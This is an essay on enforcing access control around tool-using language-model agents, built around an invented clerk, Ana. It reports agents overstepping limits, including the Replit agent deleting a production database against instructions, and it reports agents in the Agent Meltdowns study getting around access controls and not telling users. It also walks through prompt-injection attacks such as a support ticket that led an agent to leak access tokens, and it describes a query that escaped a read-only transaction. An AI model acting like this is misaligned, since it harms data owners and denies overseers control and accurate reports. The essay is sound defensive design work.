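# Where to enforce permissions in systems built on large language models

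## What access control assumes and what a language model changes

Access control limits who may read, change or use what a computer system holds. It developed with the time-sharing machines of the 1960s and 1970s, which many people used at once. According to Lampson's *Protection* (1971), the original motive was to stop one user's malice or carelessness from damaging another's work. Most business systems now have some version of it, from file servers that reject unknown users to payment systems that limit how much a clerk can transfer.

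Large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have recently become part of such systems. A model on its own only produces text, but developers connect it to databases, mailboxes and payment services, and its output then selects what those services do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

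A developer can enforce permissions in the application layer, the ordinary software around the model, which can check every request. Or the developer can write the rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because it comes with no guarantee. The choice depends partly on which assumptions behind ordinary access checks still hold once a model sits between the user and the data.

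### The list and its assumptions

In an invented example, Ana is a company clerk who may read supplier invoices and pay verified suppliers up to €5,000 a day in total, but may not read payroll. She works through an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reaches the company's systems through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and is shared by all its users. Because the assistant also serves the payroll office and the finance director, the company lets that account read everything and pay up to €100,000.

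| Principal | Supplier invoices | Payments | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | pay verified suppliers, up to €5,000 a day in total | no entry |
| Payroll officer | no entry | no entry | read, change |
| Assistant's service account | read | pay up to €100,000 | read |

A principal is a person, program or service in whose name a request arrives. Lampson described a table, which he called an access matrix, with a row for each principal and a column for each protected object. Each cell lists what that principal may do to that object. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so designers store it by column or by row. A column stored with its object is an access control list (ACL), which records who may do what to that object. For example, a payroll database's ACL might name the payroll officer and a service account. If designers instead store each row with its principal, the entries are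 capabilities, unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to use the object they name.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* advised designers to refuse access by default and grant only what someone has listed. Under this approach, nobody has to write a rule to stop Ana from reading payroll. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

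Ana's payment cell is harder to enforce than her payroll cell. Whether a payment fits within her limit of €5,000 a day depends on what she has already paid that day, which a plain list can't record. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar case, a file that people may open only on weekdays between nine and four. They proposed making one program the only way to access the data and having it apply whatever rule the owner has coded. In Ana's company that program is the payment service, which has to keep a running total.

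Access control protects anything only if the system has a reliable record of who is asking, checks every access, and gives the requester no way to alter the check. The early papers on protection treat each of these as something engineers have to build.

Lampson illustrated identity with an idealised system in which programs share nothing and can only send each other messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The operating system itself adds the sender's number, and nothing the sender writes can change it. The number is not secret, but knowing it doesn't help anyone impersonate program 6389. Saltzer and Schroeder based their notion of a principal on the same kind of label, which ties a running program's actions to someone accountable for them. They added that the tie between person and label needs protection, just as the access list does.

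Their principle of complete mediation requires every access to pass the check, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They distrusted programs that remember an earlier approval to save time, because the permission may have changed since then.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had already brought the requirements together. The Air Force worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate login and could write programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks each reference a program makes against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must always run, it must resist tampering, and it must be small enough to test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold. The panel then assessed a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635, against these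 requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended the confinement for most of its own work, including work it did on a user's behalf. The operating system did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, since it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively, and several penetration exercises had succeeded against it.

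Anderson also stated explicitly that the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, which something else has to provide. A monitor can meet all of Anderson's conditions and still apply the wrong person's permissions if a request reaches it under the wrong name.

Current usage divides the monitor's job between a policy decision point, which decides whether the rules allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which intercepts the request and carries out the decision. In Lampson's example, a single file-handling program did both. It looked up the caller's entry and refused the read if the entry lacked "read". Both arrangements are deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code gives the same answer for the same request, policy and state.

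Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should run with the fewest permissions needed for the job, so that an error does less damage and investigators have fewer programs to examine afterwards. The assistant's service account breaks this principle whenever Ana uses it, because it carries permissions for payroll and €100,000 when her work needs only the invoices and €5,000.

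### Hardy's compiler

An account with too many permissions would matter less if the checks around it tested what Ana is allowed to do. A mishap at Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company, shows how they can test what the program is allowed to do instead. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* calls it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company had also modified the compiler to record statistics on how customers used the programming language in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", a permission to write in its own directory.

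SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

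None of the assumptions behind the list had obviously failed. The operating system correctly identified the program making the request, the request went through the check, and nobody had tampered with the check. The operating system tested whether the compiler could write in SYSX and correctly found that it could. No component tested the permission that mattered, which was whether the user who had typed the name could write there.

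In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the license, and could not specify to the operating system which one a given request relied on. That makes it a confused deputy, a program led into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler can't refuse to write output files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to want them there. It can't refuse SYSX, because the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and because someone with proper rights in SYSX may want output there. Banning only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have to be changed whenever staff added another. Hardy insists that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody added the license, and a reviewer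 would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice that.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, so a request for BILL on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators by the last time Hardy wrote it down. He preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, the staff give it a ticket for STAT, and each write uses one of the two. A customer with no right to BILL has no ticket for it to give the compiler.

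Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. His story alone doesn't prove this, since it includes a repair to the existing system that handled the BILL case. He also worked for a company with its own capability-based operating system. Capabilities have drawbacks too. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that accountability is harder to pinpoint when a system checks only the capability and not who is presenting it. A safer conclusion is that a check can apply the right person's permissions only if the request carries a reliable mark of whose authority it uses. Tymshare's system call supplied such a mark, and so does a capability.

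### One request through a language model

Like the compiler, the assistant at Ana's company acts for a user and also has authority of its own. Understanding where Ana's identity can be lost requires knowing how a model comes to act.

A language model acts through tool calls. A tool call is structured output that names an operation and supplies its arguments. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then issue another call. A model that chooses and issues tool calls over several steps is an agent.

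Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for €1,200.

| Step | What happens | Ana's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Ana logs in and types her request | The application holds it in her session |
| Context | The application joins its instructions, the tool definitions, Ana's message and the invoice into one text for the model | Present only as words, if the developer includes it |
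| Tool call | The model returns the name of an operation and its arguments | Absent, unless the developer defines an argument for it, which the model then fills in |
| Execution | Application code sends the payment order with a stored credential | Drops out if the credential belongs to the service account |
| Service check | The payment service compares the credential with its list | The service applies the €100,000 limit |
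| Result | The application adds the outcome to the context and the model continues | The payment service's log names the service account |

The payment goes through, as it should, because Ana is within her limit. But if she had asked for €50,000, the payment service would have approved it in the same way.

The first fundamental change is in the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one moment. Even the tool definitions are text; OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the platform inserts them into the system message. The operating system stamped the number on Lampson's message, and the sender could not change it. Ana's name in the context has no such protection, because it is ordinary text and any document that the application loads may contain a different name.

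Developers can weaken access control further by asking the model to supply the user's identity in a tool call. To illustrate this mistake, the security firm Quarkslab built a medical assistant whose lookup tool accepted a patient number from the model and returned that patient's records without checking the number against the logged-in user. Quarkslab attributes the flaw to the tool, regardless of the model's instructions. With a few lines of code, the tool can either compare the number with the session or drop the argument and take the number from the session directly. OpenAI similarly advises, as general good practice, that a refund tool should not have an order-number argument if the application already has the order number.

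The loss at execution recreates Hardy's case. Surapani and colleagues note that a check inside the service that owns the data is mature technology, but that the service often receives only the identity of the credential holder. They also find a general trade-off in where to put enforcement points. A check closer to the resource and further from the model has more power to stop an action and is harder to get around, but it has less information about the task.

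Complete mediation is easier when the application executes tool calls itself, because each call passes through the developer's own code, which can check permissions before running it. Anthropic also offers tools that it runs on its own servers, such as web search. A single request may set off several searches before anything returns to the application, so the developer can't insert a check before each one.

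*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) contains a formal version of the confused deputy. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. The problem arises when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

If Ana asks for the payroll file, the assistant can fetch it because R contains the service account's pair, even though it doesn't contain hers. The paper attributes the failure to the agent, which it says should recognise that the user's permissions apply. Quarkslab places the fault in the tool, which is more useful to a builder because code can compare two identities on every call. Whether a model recognises that the user's permissions apply depends on its training, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of the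 user who prompts them.

The request can also come from someone other than Ana. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent that outside content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text that calls for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent, which handles finance, without the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that the order began in a stranger's email.

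The two routes need different remedies. If every service received Ana's identity with each request, the payroll database would refuse her the file and the payment service would refuse the €50,000 payment. The payment service would still accept a €4,000 payment to a verified supplier, even if an email had prompted it and Ana had never wanted it, because she is allowed to make that payment. Her limit would cap the damage at €5,000 a day.

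### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in a document, message or web page that the model reads. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that the problem may never go away. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals who think they have met this problem before.

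SQL injection is a familiar attack. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from its values, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Prompt injection looks like the same confusion of data with instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text with an instruction to approve the candidate.

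David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because the fix for databases doesn't work for language models. A database engine already distinguishes commands from values, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the same way whether the earlier ones came from the developer, the user or a stranger's CV. Developers can mark outside text as data, scan for attacks, or train models to give priority to instructions from certain sources. In David C's account, all of these add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

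David C's post is inconsistent about how strong this conclusion is. In some places he writes that injection may never be fully mitigated, or that there is a good chance it never will be, and in others that the risk can't be mitigated at all. The more cautious wording fits his argument better. Because a model processes everything as tokens, nothing in its design guarantees the separation. That doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail, which has to be measured.

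The missing guarantee is still serious for permission rules. Anderson required that the requester be unable to tamper with the check. When the payroll rule is a sentence in the model's instructions, the model performs the check by processing that sentence along with everything else in the context, some of which comes from the requester or from people with no account. They can add text that changes what the model does with the rule, even though they can't delete it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot serve as a policy enforcement point, and that a system should treat the model's output as a proposal for other components to authorise.

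The NCSC makes similar recommendations. Developers and risk owners should know that some risk will remain whatever product they buy. Designers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and should judge the worst case as if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. They should also mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor defence because an attacker can always rephrase. Operators should log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigate failed calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

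He also passes on a design rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive because nobody has to judge whether the text is hostile. But according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author accepted that it would massively limit what agents can do. Ana's assistant could no longer pay an invoice it had just read, because the supplier who wrote it has no right to order payments from her company.

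## Tracing how a working check approves the wrong request

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's text, so a reviewer has to find out what the checks in ordinary code would let through if the model followed that text. The reviewer needs to know which facts each check uses and who supplied them, as well as whether the check runs, because the check that Hardy's compiler passed was running correctly.

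### Listing the facts behind each check

The reviewer starts by listing every operation the model's tools can perform, along with the checks a call to each must pass. A list of checks alone would omit operations that have none. For each check, the reviewer records the facts that decide the outcome, such as the caller's identity, the owner of a record or the existence of an approval, and traces each one back through the code to where it entered the system. It may have come from the login session, a database, the user's browser or the model's output. If the person the check should restrain could have chosen the fact, or written the text the model took it from, the check gives no protection against that person.

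Suppose Ana's company has extended the assistant since launch. It can now pay an unverified supplier if the finance director approves. It can also list a clerk's past payments, search invoices by writing database queries, and change the bank details on file for a supplier. The review might produce this table.

| Operation | Check | Deciding fact | Who supplied the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a verified supplier | The amount is within the caller's limit | The caller's identity | The application, which sends the service account's credential for every user |
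| Pay an unverified supplier | The finance director has approved | A field named "approved" | The model |
| List past payments | The payments belong to the user number in the call | The user number | The model |
| Search invoices | The query only reads invoices | The text of the query | The model |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | None | Nobody; a clerk used to phone the supplier |

A tester could try each of the four existing checks and find that it works. The payment service rejects a payment of €100,001, and the tool for unverified suppliers rejects any call in which "approved" is false. Ana could still pay €50,000, or pay an unverified supplier after mentioning in the chat that the director was happy with it. She may have honestly misunderstood the director, and the model may have turned her remark into an approval.

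The model can safely supply some facts. When Ana asks to pay €1,200, it has to copy the amount and the supplier into the tool call. A wrong amount could cause a mistaken payment, but it can't raise her limit, provided the payment service identifies her and checks the amount against its own running total. The amount and the supplier describe her request, while her user number and the director's approval are grounds for allowing it, so those two have to come from a source that neither she nor the model can write to.

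### A credential that the rules exempt

The limit on Ana's payments fails because the payment service receives the same credential no matter who makes the request. In 2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated a similar failure in a database from Supabase, a company that provides databases to application developers. Supabase's databases support row-level security, which is rules inside the database that determine which rows of a table each caller may read or change.

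In the scenario, a developer asks an agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through Supabase's connector for the Model Context Protocol. One ticket, filed by an outsider, contains instructions addressed to the agent. The agent follows them, reads a table of private access tokens and copies the tokens into the ticket, where the outsider can see them. The agent can read that table because it uses an account called service_role, which "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections", according to General Analysis's report, quoted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025).

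Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the claim that the connector bypasses row-level security, saying the rules "remain fully enforced". It concedes that a connector may run at a higher privilege, "as was this case". The two accounts are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, but those rules did not cover service_role. A reviewer who confirms that row-level security is on therefore learns little without also knowing which account the agent uses. Supabase added that it knew of no reported case of a customer losing data this way, so the evidence here comes from a demonstration rather than a reported loss.

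To list tickets, the agent needed only a database account that could read the ticket table and nothing else. That account would have kept the agent from reading the tokens, whatever the ticket contained. This restriction belongs in the database, where it applies to every query the agent sends. Sending the developer's identity to the database in place of the shared account would keep Ana out of payroll, but it probably would not have prevented this failure. A developer who can give an agent the service_role credential can presumably read the token table as well, so the database would have approved the same query in the developer's name.

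Supabase first tried fixes closer to the model. Its engineers wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which were more likely to be fooled. They also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and Supabase concluded that such guardrails aren't enough on their own. It now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of a running service.

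The connector also has a read-only mode, in which Supabase runs the agent's queries as a database user who cannot write, and a setting that confines the agent to a single project. Supabase recommends using both by default and fills them in when a developer copies the connection address from its website. A developer who writes the address by hand and omits the project setting gives the agent access to every project in the account. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default, omitting the setting would give the agent access to none of them.

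As Willison notes, read-only mode would have interrupted the demonstration, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, and whether they could then have left by another path depends on where data can go after a permitted read.

### Facts from the wrong source

Quarkslab's medical assistant looked up whichever patient number the model supplied. The same mistake can occur when the information comes from the user's browser, as a flaw in Supabase's AI assistant shows. This assistant helps customers write database queries and sends some of their data to OpenAI, whose model generates the text. Each customer organisation chooses how much data the assistant may share.

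According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8*, a report on the flaw, Supabase's server looked up the consent setting of the organisation named in the request. The tools then ran on the project named in the same request, which could belong to a different organisation. One organisation's consent could therefore release another's table structure, logs and rows. The user's own permissions still applied, because the tools ran with that user's credential. But the organisation's decision about what might leave its database could be bypassed, because the person making the request chose which organisation's consent the server checked. The check belongs on Supabase's server, which can look up which organisation owns the project.

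The report describes a related fault in the protection for health data. Supabase's web page turned sharing off for organisations that were subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and had sensitive projects, but the server did not repeat the check. The page runs on the user's computer, so the user can skip the check. A reviewer who traced the fact "this organisation allows sharing" back to its source would have found both faults without knowing anything about language models.

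A check can also approve the wrong request when it doesn't verify who made a click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security firm Manifold Security found this flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could generate the click, and Claude would then read the user's mail, documents or calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. The extension should verify that a person made the click when it receives it, before giving the task to the model.

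Ana's company can repair two rows of its table in the same way. The tool that lists past payments can take the user number from her login session, as in the repair to Quarkslab's tool. The session can't supply the "approved" field because the approval comes from somebody else, so the payment service has to look for a record that the finance director created while logged in. That record should name the supplier and the amount, so that an approval for a €300 order of chairs can't be used for a €30,000 order of something else.

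### Queries and commands that the model writes

Ana's invoice search is a harder problem because the model writes the entire command, including which tables to read and what to do with them. Parameterised queries can't help here, since no developer has written the command in advance. The database receives the command from a trusted application, over a connection that can also read payroll.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of this arrangement in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a small job-listings site with a chatbot. LangChain, a software library that connects models to other programs, prompted the model to turn each question into a database query, ran the query, and gave the model the result to write an answer. The database connection had permission to use every table and run every kind of command, and any limits were in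 the model's instructions.

The researchers repeated each attack 30 times on a chatbot that used a version of GPT-3.5. In every run with LangChain's standard instructions, the chatbot read, altered or deleted whatever a visitor asked it to. The researchers then added instructions against changing data, and others against reading data that the user should not see. An attacker could get around both kinds in every run. The researchers also planted text in a database record, which took effect when an innocent user's question led the model to read it. One such attack, which falsified the chatbot's answer, succeeded every time when the chatbot ran a single query per question, and in 60 per cent of runs when it could run several.

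Those rates are less precise than they look. The researchers set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so 30 runs of one attack provide much less evidence than 30 independent trials would. Their comparison of models is more informative. They tried the attacks on seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and succeeded on every one that could write well-formed queries.

Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences: narrower database permissions, software that rewrites each query before it runs, a second model that inspects the text, and loading the data a user needs into the prompt in advance so that the model doesn't have to write a query. In their tests on one application, the defences worked with an acceptable loss of speed, though they acknowledged that soundness and automation needed more work. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletions and alterations, because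 the database would have refused the command however the visitor had phrased the request. Narrower permissions alone would not stop one visitor from reading another's rows in a table that both can access. That requires query rewriting or row-level rules.

The models in the study have become obsolete since 2023, and its success rates are a poor guide to current ones. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested seven models in a purpose-built web application, with five scenarios in which an attacker tried to make the server send web requests it should not send. The models differed widely in how often they complied. The paper concludes that the flaw lies in the application around the model, and that the choice of model affects how likely an attack is to succeed.

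They also extend the analysis beyond databases. A model's text may end up in a user's browser, in a template engine that assembles web pages, or in a program that runs operating-system commands, and each of these can treat part of the text as code. In their account, the weakness usually already exists in the component that receives the text, because its developers assumed that the text came from a friendly source. The model gives the attacker a way to reach that component. Prior research or public reports document five of the eight types of attack they describe. They constructed the other three by analogy and tested one of those, the web requests.

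Developers have also moved some restrictions from the model's instructions into code, where they can still fail. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines a connector that Anthropic published in November 2024 as a reference example. It was meant to let agents query PostgreSQL, a widely used database, without changing anything. The connector ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a unit of work during which the database refuses all changes. But it accepted any text as a query, including text that closed the transaction and then continued with further commands. The read-only restriction no longer applied to those commands, so the connector did not meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor resist tampering.

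Datadog's researchers recommend that the connector send each query in a form that allows only one command, so that nothing can follow the end of the transaction. They also recommend that the connector log in to the database as a user without write permission, so that the database rejects any change, inside or outside a transaction. Even with both checks, one person's query could alter a setting, such as the time limit for queries, that then applied to the next person's query, because the connector reused its database connections. The corrected version therefore discards the connection after each call.

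Somebody had reported the flaw eight days after the connector's release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the packaged version that developers install kept the flaw. In August, Datadog counted 21,000 weekly downloads of that package. A reviewer who finds such a connector in an application needs to check the installed version as well as the published code.

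The fix for Ana's invoice search is a separate database user that can read only invoices. The model can then write any query without reaching payroll. If the clerks' questions are much the same every month, the company could instead write a handful of fixed queries and let the model fill in only the supplier and the dates, which would make parameterised queries possible again. Datadog's researchers point out that agents often need more open-ended tools than fixed queries, and for those tools the database user's permissions matter most.

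### A check that used to be a person

The last row of Ana's table contains no check. Before the assistant took over, a clerk who received an invoice with a new bank account number phoned the supplier to ask whether it was genuine. The clerk always did this, so nobody made it a rule in the payment system. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that much real-world authorisation was never written into software and depended on the discretion of whoever handled the request. When an agent takes over the job, that discretion disappears, but the systems behind it keep running as before. The article's main example is the takeover of thousands of Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026.

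Meta, which owns Instagram, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025. The company promised to make recovering a locked account "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Meta launched the assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 and advertised round-the-clock help with tasks such as updating a password or changing profile settings (Meta, 2026). The assistant could therefore start changes that determine who controls an account.

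At the end of May, instructions for abusing the assistant spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which someone asked the assistant to link a new email address to another person's account, and the assistant sent a password reset code to that address. Intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also took over short account names, which have a high resale value.

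Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The abuse may have begun earlier, since Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. The number of victims may be lower, because some of the password resets Meta counted may have been made by the accounts' rightful owners. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone) and had probably been accessed afterwards.

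In the letter that accompanied the notice, Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug "in a separate code path". People could ask the assistant to send a password reset link to their email address. The system should have rejected the request if that address differed from the one on the account, but it didn't check this properly and sent the link to the address they had given.

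Others blamed the assistant. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its 'AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) presented the notice as an admission, and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported that hackers had repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion.

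Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the episode hardly counted as prompt injection and that the mistake was connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. Stack Overflow went further and argued that a more capable model would have given away the same accounts.

The published descriptions suggest that Meta's critics are right about the design and that Meta is right on the narrower question of the model. Nothing in them suggests that the attackers had to talk the assistant out of a rule. A genuine owner with a new email address could have made the same request in the same words, and the assistant had no reliable way to tell the two apart from the conversation. Stack Overflow's prediction about better models remains untested, though. A model trained to look for fraud might have flagged a request for an account that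 belonged to the White House and had posted nothing since 2017, but it would have had much less reason to flag requests for most of the 20,225 accounts.

Meta's explanation also complicates the claim that human judgement was missing. If the letter is accurate, software was supposed to make the comparison and failed. Stack Overflow argues that a support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Some would have, but as Goldin noted, attackers deceive human support staff too. Both explanations could be true if staff used to provide a second check, which would have made a bug in the software matter less. Meta has not published enough about its earlier procedure to show whether they did.

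A check is also weak when the person making the request can supply the facts it relies on. Engadget, citing the site Neowin, reports that the assistant relied partly on the user's location, and that attackers made their connections appear to come from the victim's area. A familiar location is useful evidence when an honest user logs in, but whoever makes the connection can choose where it appears to come from. Attackers could trigger password resets on accounts with two-factor authentication but could not get into them, because the second factor was something only the owner had.

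The check that Meta described would have stopped the attack. It belongs in the service that sends the reset link, because every request for a link has to go through that service, whether it comes from the assistant, a web form or a member of staff. The service wouldn't need to compare email addresses if the tool didn't accept one and always used the address on file. OpenAI's advice about refund tools and order numbers follows the same reasoning.

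The Stack Overflow article proposes a different test, in which the function that changes the recovery address first confirms that the logged-in user owns the account. This works for someone who is already logged in, but it would block everyone the recovery tool was built for, because a person who is locked out has no session. Sending the link to the address on file helps people who have forgotten their password, but not those who have also lost access to their mailbox. They need some other proof of ownership, and the article's recommendation for account recovery, a human approval or a hard rule in code, suits them better than its sample function.

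Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links that attackers had obtained and reset the passwords of affected accounts. According to *this week in security*, it also removed the code path that let the chatbot reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots. Stack Overflow adds that logging each action with the user, session and prompt behind it might have exposed the attack sooner, because the same sensitive operation was running repeatedly for unrelated accounts.

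A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking the people who used to do the work which requests they turned down and why. At Ana's company, the clerk would mention the phone calls. The payment system could then hold any change of bank details until a staff member has logged in and recorded a call to the supplier. The number for that call has to come from the company's existing records, because whoever sent the invoice chose the phone number printed on it.

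## Deciding which permission rules can be left to the model

The payment system could require the phone call to the supplier because it can check for a record of the call. The clerks also used to notice when an invoice looked odd and knew what not to mention in an email to a supplier, but these judgments are harder to put into code. The company could write them into the assistant's instructions instead. Putting every other rule there too would be quicker than changing the payment service, so the company needs a way to tell which rules belong in code.

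### Exact rules and vague ones

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, sorts rules by how precisely they are stated, from strict to fuzzy, and by how firmly the system enforces them. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement depends on a machine-learning model and may fail. The framework also covers where in the system enforcement happens, because several layers protect better than one.

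Code can enforce a strict rule, such as a ban on certain words, by comparing text with a list, but only a trained classifier can attempt to enforce a fuzzy rule such as a ban on hateful speech. Baracaldo considers both arrangements sound and suggests that some systems should use them together. Developers should avoid soft enforcement of a strict rule that code could enforce. "Pretty Please" enforcement produces this mismatch because developers can use it to attempt any rule, including rules that a database could apply exactly. Baracaldo thinks it is popular because it requires only a prompt.

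Baracaldo's main example is a 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. That rule is exact, and the database could have enforced it if the agent had used an account without write permission. A coding agent usually needs write permission, so somebody would have had to withdraw it for as long as the ban lasted. That is more work than typing an instruction, but the instruction left the agent able to delete the data.

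One incident doesn't show how often agents disregard instructions. Baracaldo also cites *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with no attacker present and simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7 per cent of the runs with such an error, the agent then did something dangerous, such as exploring systems without authorisation or getting around access controls. In more than half of those cases, it never told the user.

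Ana's company might sort its rules like this.

| Rule | Can the company state it exactly? | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks may not read payroll | Yes, by leaving them off the list | The payroll database |
| A clerk may pay up to €5,000 a day | Yes, with a running total | The payment service |
| An unverified supplier needs the finance director's approval | Yes, as a record the director created | The payment service |
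| Emails to suppliers must not reveal confidential matters | In part | Code for account numbers and other fixed patterns, the model for the rest |
| Suspicious invoices need a second look | No | The model flags them and a clerk decides |

Some rules are vague only because nobody has decided exactly what they should require. If the company's handbook says that clerks should not make "large" payments alone, a manager can choose a figure and the payment service can enforce it. A rule about suspicious invoices can't be made precise in this way, because no figure defines what makes an invoice suspicious.

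### Working out what a requester may do

A developer might reasonably ask whether current models still need the first three rules in code, since putting them there takes effort. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measures how well agents work out on their own whether a requester is entitled to what they ask for. In one example, which could arise at Ana's company, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent has to find the payment policy, learn that the recipient must have passed verification, and check this before opening the recipient's confidential bank record.

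Each task comes in two versions, which Zhao and Lin call worlds. The tools, policies and records are the same in both except for one fact, such as whether the recipient has passed verification, which makes the request legitimate in only one of them. In 98 of the 100 pairs, everything the agent receives at the start is also identical, so it can't tell the worlds apart until it looks up the fact with ordinary business tools. It passes a pair only if it completes the work in the authorised world and does no harm in either one. An agent that always refuses or always complies therefore fails every pair. Ordinary code scores each run from a log of the tool calls and the final state of the records.

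In 42 of the tasks, reading something is itself a violation unless a condition is met. This is the benchmark's most useful feature, because a test of only payments and other final actions would miss an agent that opened a confidential file, found that it shouldn't have, and then refused the request.

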